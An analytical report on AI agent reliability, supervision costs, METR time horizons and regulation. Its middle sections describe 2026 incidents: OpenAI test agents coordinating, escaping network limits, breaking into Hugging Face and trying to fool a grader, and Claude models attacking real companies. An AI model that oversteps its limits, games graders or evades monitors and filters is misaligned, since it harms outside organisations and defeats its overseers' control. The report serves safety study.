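Some people on AI safety forums argue that unreliability can make supervision stronger. The easiest way to use an agent is to give it a goal and a computer and let it work. It takes more effort to have someone review its plan before it acts and measure its progress independently. If the agent often fails, this effort is worthwhile because the results would otherwise be useless. As agents improve, that reason weakens and people are more tempted to skip the checks.

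Others in the same discussion doubt that people would become so careless. They expect people to leave an agent alone mainly on tasks like those it has already done well, and they think users would notice a broken website or stolen money. They also expect legal liability to keep companies cautious. The reply is that problems may go unnoticed, just as employees can cut corners for years before anyone finds out.

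The time needed for checking supports the argument that better agents will get less supervision. Suppose a careful review takes five minutes and always finds the failure. If 100 tasks in 1,000 fail, a supervisor finds one failure for every 50 minutes of work on average. If only one in 1,000 fails, finding it takes about 83 hours. A company might reasonably decide that this is too long to spend catching a minor bug, but not too long to spend preventing the loss of its customer records. Supervisors who check less as agents improve may therefore have noticed that most reviews find nothing, rather than become complacent.

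The Claude Code data fit only part of the forum argument. Claude's mistakes gave Anthropic a reason to build the classifier, which is an independent check of the kind the argument predicts. But many users had switched off manual approval despite those mistakes. Approving each request took time, whereas the classifier uses a little extra computing and lets users do other things. Unreliability seems to produce lasting checks mainly when they require little from the user.

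People could also save effort by reviewing only irreversible actions, which made up about eight in every 1,000 actions in Anthropic's sample. But the agent or the classifier would have to recognise those actions first, which the agents in Wang and colleagues' simulations often failed to do.

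## Capable agents that exceeded their task: the Hugging Face break-in

The users of coding agents were mostly supervising software that did what they asked and sometimes got it wrong. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. They had kept working on tasks that many of them could not complete by the permitted means. This persistence makes an agent more reliable at difficult work but also gives it more chances to go past the limits people set.

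### What happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. Each agent attacks its own target program and proves its success by retrieving a piece of hidden data, called a flag. The instructions allowed agents to exploit only one specified flaw per task. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, the company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure their maximum ability. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

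OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July. Some of them found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which peaked on 11 July.

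The agents ran their own code on 41 parts of Hugging Face's live data-processing system, took login details and downloaded four private collections of source code. They gained administrator-level access to several groups of servers less than 13 hours after running code on the first of those parts. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and disclosed the break-in three days later. OpenAI linked it to its own agents only on 20 July.

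About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several warning signs. Agents in training had been leaving one another messages since May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were doing the same, but the people on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity took down an internal service. OpenAI fixed the weakness it had found and restarted the tests. Its staff had looked at the alert and misjudged it, unlike Bainbridge's operators, who miss faults because their attention fades.

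### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Within hours, agents on the message board worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without attacking the target at all. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that a grader would check how they had obtained the flag. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool this grader and searched Hugging Face for files that might show how it worked.

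Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking information about the scoring system or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. It identified learning about the scoring as the main goal for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail.

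The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still unreliable in the ordinary sense. OpenAI had never set up the check they feared, so they could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had. Some also thought that Hugging Face might host the programs they had to attack, and others confidently but wrongly predicted when their computers would restart.

Sharing results helped them make up for this. Suppose an attack needs five separate discoveries and each agent has a 0.5% chance of making any one of them. A single agent would almost never make all five. If 700 agents try and post every discovery for the others to use, the chance that at least one of them makes a given discovery is 1 − 0.995⁷⁰⁰, or 97%. The group then makes all five about 86% of the time. These figures are invented, and copies of one model probably share blind spots, so the real advantage would be smaller.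 But the buffer argument depends on one agent having to get a long sequence right, which isn't necessary when many agents can build on one another's successes.

Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the others, and the investigators did not notice agents trying to benefit from the group's work without contributing. The agents cooperated within hours, though they also impersonated one another by accident and overwrote one another's work. They were nearly all copies of one model, whereas titotal had doubted that thousands of very different AIs would trust one another enough to conspire.

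The investigation has important limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered and could remove confidential information from the published version, although the investigators say they noted any removal that mattered to their conclusions. They had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 records of agents' work, most of them extremely long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The account may therefore be too favourable to the agents or overstate how well they coordinated.

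### Persistence as a source of risk

On 20 July, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a post about a model it had built to work alone for very long periods. The post reports that earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

In one internal test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The benchmark came with instructions to post results publicly on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the restrictions meant to keep it off the internet, then published its work. Earlier models had found no weakness and had given up on that part of the job. In another case, the model disguised a login credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it, and told the user it was doing so.

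Persistence is close to what the Princeton researchers called robustness, the ability to keep working when a tool fails. A blocked connection may be a fault or a deliberate limit. An agent that has learned to get round faults will also get round limits unless it has learned to tell the two apart. OpenAI's technical report contains evidence of this. During training, the models behind the Hugging Face attack increasingly probed the systems around them, especially when expected tools were missing or broken. Some of this probing earned them a reward, which made them more likely to repeat it.

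In ExploitGym, the trouble was also linked to tasks that agents could not finish. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board the longer it let them work.

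In an invented example, a stuck agent has a 2% chance of breaking a rule in each hour of work. It would break a rule about 1% of the time if it gave up after half an hour, and about 62% of the time if it kept going for 48 hours.

In the model of expected harm, the rate of deliberate attempts (m) is fixed, but the OpenAI evidence suggests that it rises the longer an agent is stuck. Better agents get stuck on fewer tasks, which should lower m, but they also keep trying for longer on the tasks that remain, which could raise it. Some tasks can't be completed by the permitted means, however good the agent is. The effect of progress on m therefore depends on how many such tasks people set, and on whether agents learn to report that a task is impossible.

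Another kind of reliability, remembering instructions, clearly helped. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, as the HORIZON researchers had also reported, and that training the model to remember them kept it within its limits for longer. An agent can thus get better at finishing tasks without getting better at following instructions, so a high success rate does not show whether its instruction-following has improved.

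OpenAI suspended access to the model and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it, because a series of steps that each look acceptable may lead to something the user would never approve. When OpenAI replayed some earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be minor. Several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI said it had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards by the monitored model, which was in internal use. The same day, it also found evidence linking its test agents, which ran with fewer safeguards, to the break-in at Hugging Face.

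### Other tests in which agents went too far

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. In all six, the model had to find a flag on another machine. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding with the company that provided the test environment.

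Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real.

- Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name instead. In all four of its runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, and it continued each time. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Early on, it had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date was in 2026.
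- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the company was real and stopped.

Mythos 5's attack is another example of persistence. It needed an account to publish the package, an email address to open the account, and a phone number to get the email address. It failed to get money for a phone number, then found an email provider that did not ask for one. A less persistent agent would have stopped at one of these obstacles, and nobody would have been harmed.

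Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which is probably too low an estimate of how often Claude would attack a real system within its reach. The estimate should count only the runs in which Claude came across such a system, and there were probably far fewer of those.

AISI has found similar behaviour in models from several companies. It counts an action as cheating if the agent goes outside its task, or does something explicitly forbidden, in order to succeed. Every model AISI tested on cyber tasks tried to cheat at least sometimes, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). In September, AISI reported on tests in which agents could attack simulated suppliers of their target's software, although nobody had asked them to. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6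 Sol. Astra still went outside its task in a minority of cases when AISI stated the limits explicitly, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | Limits the agents were given | Internet access | Safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Use only the specified flaw | Blocked, but agents got round the block | Cyber filters off | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face |
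| Anthropic, from April | No limits on where to look for the flag | Live by mistake | Filters and usual monitoring off, safety training kept | Three organisations breached in six runs |
| AISI, July | Attack only the named networks | Live on purpose | Cyber filters off | 19 events outside the limits, two of them by GPT-5.6 Sol |
| AISI, September | Task did not call for attacks on suppliers | Simulated | Cyber filters off | Unrequested attacks in 29.2% of runs (Astra) and 6.3% (Sol) |

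The figures for AISI's July test come from OpenAI, whose model caused two of the 19 events. Another company's models caused the rest.

The rise from 6.3% for Sol to 29.2% for Astra could be due to Astra's greater skill rather than a greater inclination to attack. AISI counted completed attacks, which require skill as well as an attempt, and Astra is much more skilled. It solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run, while Sol never solved it. In the model of expected harm, the result measures m and c together, and their combination grew more than fourfold from Sol to Astra under these conditions.

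### Accident, misaligned action or a third kind of failure

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to accidents or operational failures than to alignment failures, because it had given the models false information about where they were. That fairly describes much of what happened, but not the behaviour of Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising that its target was real. In two of the four runs, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic is encouraged that its newest model stopped, but accepts that three models in three different tests are not a controlled comparison.

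Some early accounts of the Hugging Face break-in also made it look like an accident. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were not explicitly hacking and had just been completing a task. It quoted Hugging Face employee Adrien Carreira, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The later investigation supports him on motive but contradicts the idea that the agents did not know what they were doing. In the records that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and none concluded that it was allowed. One refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. Another decided against restarting or deleting servers but kept using stolen login details.

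Random error does not explain the attack either. Of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Hägele and colleagues expected AI failures to vary from one attempt to the next, but most of these agents did the same thing.

OpenAI now says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents' actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considers the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security. The agents also tried to deceive. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the records they studied, though all the falsifications they found were small tests. In the cases they saw, agents wanted to fool the automated grader and did not mention people. But nobody has found a goal that the agents pursued for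 its own sake after the test, and Anthropic saw no sign of one in its models.

These incidents fit better into a third category, in which an agent deliberately uses forbidden means to reach a goal that people gave it. A commenter on a METR investigator's essay in Planned Obsolescence reads the Hugging Face incident this way. In this reading, the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped it do so. That explains why impossible tasks dominated the message board and why the agents sought information about the scoring, but it explains less well why some agents sacrificed their own results to help others. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in some settings, and the agents may have extended this to strangers on the message board, but the investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose.

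| Reading | What would reduce the harm | Effect of making agents more reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Correct information, clear limits, properly sealed tests | Mostly good, since agents would judge their situation better |
| Misaligned action towards a goal of the agent's own | Tests of the agent's goals, monitoring, restricted access | Mostly bad, since the agent would succeed more often |
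| Forbidden means to an assigned end | Rewards for stopping and reporting, removal of impossible tasks, monitoring of whole sessions | Good if agents become better at keeping to limits, bad if they only become better at finishing |

The third reading gives less reason to expect severe harm than the second. An agent that is trying to pass a test has no reason to do as much damage as it can, and it should lose interest when the damage stops being useful. The message board's main organiser seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face once agents found no link to their targets. But the harm has no fixed upper limit, because it depends on what stands between the agent and its goal. The METR investigator who wrote the essay calls the incident "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get".

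The break-in also weakens a safety argument Anthropic made in February, that only a model with a stable goal would sabotage safety research across many separate conversations, and that Anthropic's tests would probably reveal such a goal. The agents at OpenAI started with no common plan, only similar tasks and a way to exchange messages, yet hundreds of them took part in the same attack. A model like theirs could pass tests that look for lasting dangerous goals.

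### What the tests imply about ordinary use

None of these tests gives a rate for ordinary use, because the developers or AISI had removed safeguards that customers' agents normally have. In a preliminary experiment after the incident, OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their ExploitGym task when it ran them with the instructions and software of its commercial products. It also found that the automatic reviewer in its coding product, Codex, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI has an interest in these results and designed the test after it knew what had gone wrong, but a large reduction is plausible because the research agents had only brief, generic instructions, whereas the Codex instructions tell a model to stay within bounds.

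Simulations of everyday work also suggest, contrary to AISI's comparison, that Astra misbehaves less than Sol. OpenAI says that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and workplace settings. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one such simulation, reviewers raised 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. In one case, Astra took a login credential and used it to read Slack messages. However, Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol did.

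Astra's rate is about one serious flag in 1,600 tasks. Companies could again cancel the gain by giving Astra more than about twice as much work as Sol. Most of these incidents would be far smaller than an attack on another company.

The test conditions also resemble ordinary use inside AI companies more than use by customers. OpenAI often trains and tests models without the safeguards it uses in its products, and its agents first left messages for one another during a training run in May. The agent that wrote the first message was also stuck, because its task depended on a protein database file it could not reach.

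## How fast reliability could rise: METR's time horizons

Unreliability can limit agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face only until developers fix it. METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how fast that is happening. The 50% horizon, the length of software task that the best model completes half the time in METR's tests, has doubled every three to seven months, depending on the period. The length it would complete 99% of the time is far shorter, and at the recent pace would probably take more than two years to reach the 50% horizon of spring 2026. Agents also do much worse on real work than on METR's tasks, so forecasters disagree about how soon the gains will matter outside tests.

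### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's current suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which a computer can score. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for successes that came from cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the human time. If h is the agent's 50% horizon, t is the time a human needs, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, then:

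**Odds of success = (h ÷ t)^β**

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A task exactly as long as the horizon has odds of 1, or a 50% chance of success. If β is 1, a task a quarter as long has odds of 4, or an 80% chance.

Agents usually finish a task several times faster than the human does. The horizon depends on which humans METR times. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code. A 16-hour horizon might therefore mean one to three hours of work for someone who knows the project.

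| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | – |

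METR (2026) published the four earliest figures in January. It corrected an error in March, which lowered its estimate for Opus 4.5 to about 4.9 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of METR's data. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives the range for Opus 4.6. METR added Mythos Preview in May.

METR estimates that the time horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The horizon grows about 3.6-fold a year at the slowest of these rates and about 17-fold at the fastest. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the computing power that developers can afford.

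Some of the fast growth may have been easy to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models of early 2024 had horizons of a few minutes, so the 89-day trend includes this easier range.

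### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that tracks the results, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. To estimate a horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model fails and some that it completes. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems, so little remained to show where its ability ended. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a human eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, so the other 26 lengths are estimates.

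METR released an update on 20 November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse at work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

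### From 50% to 99%

A user who wants to leave an agent alone needs a much higher success rate than 50%. Ord's half-life model, with its constant failure rate, converts the 50% horizon to any other success rate r:

**Horizon at success rate r = 50% horizon × ln(1/r) ÷ ln 2**

| Success rate | Horizon if the 50% horizon is 16 hours |
|---|---|
| 80% | 5.2 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes |
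| 99.9% | 83 seconds |

The horizon would have to double about 6.1 times before the agent could complete 16-hour tasks 99% of the time. If it doubled every four months, that would take 24 months from the release of Mythos Preview, until spring 2028. It would take 18 months (until autumn 2027) if the horizon doubled every 89 days, and 43 months (until late 2029) if it doubled every seven months.

These dates are probably too early, because the formula doesn't fit the measurements well. METR originally estimated the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes. From that, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR estimated only 27 minutes. The 50% horizon was therefore almost 11 times as long as the 80% horizon, while the formula predicts about 3 times. Kwa and colleagues also found a larger gap than the formula predicts in earlier models, of four to six times.

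The main reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and got mixed results on the rest. An agent that lacks the skills for a third of the tasks can't reach 80% success by making fewer careless mistakes, because it needs new skills to do those tasks at all.

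METR's curve allows for this, because β can differ between agents. The table assumes the curve also holds at 99%, which METR has not tested.

| 80% horizon compared with the 50% horizon | 99% horizon if the 50% horizon is 16 hours | Doublings needed to raise it to 16 hours | Time at four months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 times shorter (constant failure rate) | 14 minutes | 6.1 | 24 months |
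| 4 times shorter | 10 minutes | 6.6 | 27 months |
| 5 times shorter (typical in early 2025) | 5 minutes | 7.7 | 31 months |
| 10.7 times shorter (Opus 4.5) | 22 seconds | 11.3 | 45 months |

Mythos Preview may be closer to the top of the table than Opus 4.5 was. Metavert gives it an 80% horizon of three to four hours, so the gap between its 80% and 50% horizons is about fourfold if the 50% horizon is 16 hours. But 16 hours is only a lower limit, so the gap could be much larger.

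METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. If one task in 50 had a faulty scoring program that rejected correct answers, no agent could score above 98%. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow about as fast as the others, since the 50% and 80% horizons have had almost the same doubling time. That is plausible, but the failures that remain at high reliability could have causes that training removes more slowly.

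### Why the Princeton gains look slower

The Princeton researchers found much slower gains in reliability, but their result and METR's can both be right. Their outcome consistency score is the same for a task that an agent passes 30% of the time as for one that it passes 70% of the time. Under the constant-rate formula, an agent's horizon has to become 3.4 times as long for its success rate on tasks of a fixed length to rise from 30% to 70%. That takes about seven months if the horizon doubles every four months, and the consistency score would be the same at the end as at the start. This may be why GPT-5.5 was barely more consistent than GPT-5.2 on GAIA, although it was far more accurate.

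The disagreement is mainly about speed, because a steadily doubling horizon also fits the Princeton team's expectation that every tenfold cut in failures will be about equally hard. Each cut takes about 3.3 doublings, or 13 months if the horizon doubles every four months. At that rate, an agent that completes 80% of its tasks, like the best one in the Princeton tests, would reach 99.9% on the same tasks after about 31 months.

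Progress on customer service or web research could well be slower than on METR's tasks. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. Much of the work companies want to delegate is of that kind.

### Real work inside AI companies

OpenAI has published agents' success rates on its own researchers' tasks. In September, it reported that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often agents finish such tasks on their own.

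| Human time needed | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also depends on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

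Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts based on it are badly misleading. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations of METR's chart give horizons 33 and 41 times longer.

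This gap matters less than it seems. If both horizons doubled every four months, the OpenAI horizon would reach the benchmark's present level after five doublings, or 20 months. Some of the gap also comes from which humans are used for comparison. Naam accepts that an expert may be up to ten times faster than the programmers METR uses to time its tasks, and a tenfold difference in speed would leave a threefold gap.

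Naam's more important claim is that the horizon for real work is also growing much more slowly. OpenAI's figures do not settle this. The rise between March and October corresponds to a doubling of the horizon every seven to eight months under the constant-rate formula, but every four to five months under METR's curve with β equal to 1, which is close to the benchmark trend. Naam measures growth at 80% success from June to October, and four months is a short time to establish a trend.

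METR's tasks also differ from real work in that few of them penalize mistakes, as Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* and METR acknowledges. An agent that deletes the wrong file during a test can often recover and still pass, so a long time horizon is weak evidence that an agent is safe around a live database.

### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, used METR's horizons to predict when an AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much that he cut his estimate of the 80% horizon such an AI would need from three years to one.

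An agent with an 80% horizon of four hours would need nine doublings to reach a working year, or about 2,000 hours. At four months per doubling, that would take until spring 2029. The group's date is earlier partly because its model allows for AI speeding up its own development.

Kokotajlo's requirement involves long projects but doesn't demand very high reliability. An agent that fails one in five year-long projects would be unacceptable in many jobs, but an AI company can run several attempts at once and test the results. AI research could therefore speed up well before agents are reliable enough to work unsupervised elsewhere.

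In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which horizon, if any, would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding. In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

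Their main reason was METR's 11-week study of Anthropic's internal data. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. But Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that figure from the public version, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

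There are good reasons to be cautious about the 2027 date. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave a speed-up of this size by November less than a 4% chance. An error that large means the estimate, the model or both were wrong, and the group has not worked out which. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with moving the dates earlier, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

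### What a faster rise would do to the risk

A small change in the doubling time greatly changes how long the buffer against harmful plans lasts. The table is for a plan that would take a skilled person one month, or 167 working hours, and in which everything must go right. It uses the constant-rate formula and starts from a 50% horizon of 16 hours in spring 2026.

| Chance of completing the plan | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
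|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Spring 2027 | 11% | 40% | 66% |
| Spring 2028 | 51% | 89% | 98% |

METR's curve gives a less dramatic result. With β equal to 1, the chance of completing a month-long plan would already have been about 9% in spring 2026, and it would rise to 43% a year later if time horizons doubled every four months. On those figures, unreliability was always weak protection against month-long plans, and a year of reliability gains would remove much of what was left.

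One result from the cyber tests roughly agrees with the constant-rate formula, which gives an agent with a 16-hour horizon a 42% chance of completing a 20-hour task. The two versions of Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated 20-hour attack 30% and 60% of the time. But neither AISI's network nor METR's tasks included opponents, so a plan that people resist would be harder to complete than a test task of the same length.

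Kwa and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they could not rule out catastrophic harm from a system with a one-month horizon, even at 50% reliability. Their central estimate was that such a system would arrive in mid-2029. A one-month horizon is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours, so it would arrive in mid-2027 if each doubling takes four months and in spring 2028 if each takes seven.

Faster progress also leaves less time for warnings. Under the constant-rate formula, the chance of completing a given plan rises from 10% to 90% in about 4.5 doublings of the time horizon, whatever the plan's length. During that period, some attempts would fail visibly and others would succeed. The period would last 31 months if the horizon doubled every seven months, 18 months if it doubled every four months, and 13 months if it doubled every 89 days. Governments responded slowly to the incidents of 2026, so they might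 act in time if they had 31 months but not if they had 13.

### When checking stops being worthwhile

The harm that reaches people can jump while reliability rises smoothly, because a company may stop reviewing an agent's work once failures are rare enough. Suppose a company gives an agent tasks that take a person one hour. Each review costs $50 and catches 95% of failures, and each uncaught failure costs $5,000. Reviewing saves money as long as more than about 1% of tasks fail. By the constant-rate formula, an agent with a 16-hour horizon fails about 4% of one-hour tasks, and its failure rate would reach 1% after its horizon doubled about twice, which would take about eight months. If the company then stopped reviewing, all of the agent's failures would get through instead of 5% of them.

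At that point the company has a good financial reason to stop reviewing. When it stops, its average loss from uncaught failures jumps from $2.50 to $50 per task, although the agent is no worse. The horizon would have to double another 4.3 times, taking about 17 months, to bring the average loss back down to $2.50. These figures are invented, but any company that reviews work to save money would face the same kind of jump.

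The threshold differs by task, so companies would probably stop checking cheap, short tasks long before expensive ones. METR has measured a related crossover, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget up to which an agent achieves the same improvement more cheaply than a human. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports estimates between $0 and $3,300 for six models tested on speeding up the training of a small language model. Humans spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain on that project, so the agents were cheaper only for very small improvements.

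A change in a product's settings can make the shift more sudden, as when Anthropic made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users. Companies' caution could delay it. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* predicts that Mythos Preview's record alone will not persuade American companies to hand over control.

A company also weighs the cost of reviewing against its own losses, but other people may bear most of the harm. If each failure in the example also cost outsiders $45,000, reviewing would be worthwhile overall until only about 0.1% of tasks failed. The company would stop about 13 months earlier, when reviewing cost more than it saved the company.

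## Tying an agent's freedom to its proven reliability

A company that stops reviewing its agent's work to save money usually doesn't have to prove to anyone that the agent is ready. Some researchers, lawmakers and developers want evidence of readiness first. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations set minimum reliability scores for agents. The EU's AI Act will require AI systems in sensitive fields to perform consistently and have human oversight. OpenAI wants written safety arguments before developers continue training their most capable models. Only the AI Act is legally binding, and the relevant parts do not apply until December 2027. Evidence of reliability is cheap to collect for short, repetitive work but extremely expensive for long tasks.

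### What the rules and proposals require

| Rule or proposal | Who has to act | What they have to do | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton recommendations | Organisations that use agents | Set minimum scores, with higher ones for unattended work | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, and partly the organisations that use them | Make effective human oversight possible | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
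| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness, and declare the accuracy | Yes, from the same dates |
| OpenAI's guidelines | OpenAI's own training teams | Write a safety argument before a training run continues | No, company policy |

The Princeton proposal would require an agent to reach minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves from a closed trial to real work, much as aircraft systems have to pass certification. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of its tasks may be a useful assistant, but Rabanser and colleagues consider it unacceptable where nobody checks its output.

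The same researchers put these ideas to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation in March 2026. Their submission, Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), adds that the required scores should depend on the work, so a chatbot that handles money needs higher scores than an internal research assistant. Organisations should also repeat the tests regularly, because an update can make an agent less reliable even if its accuracy improves.

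The response gives a reliability threshold, 99.9% to 99.999%, only for autonomous work that could endanger critical infrastructure or the public. For other work, each organisation would choose its own threshold, and an organisation that wants to use an agent soon has a reason to set it low. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that developers could train agents to score well without fixing the underlying failures.

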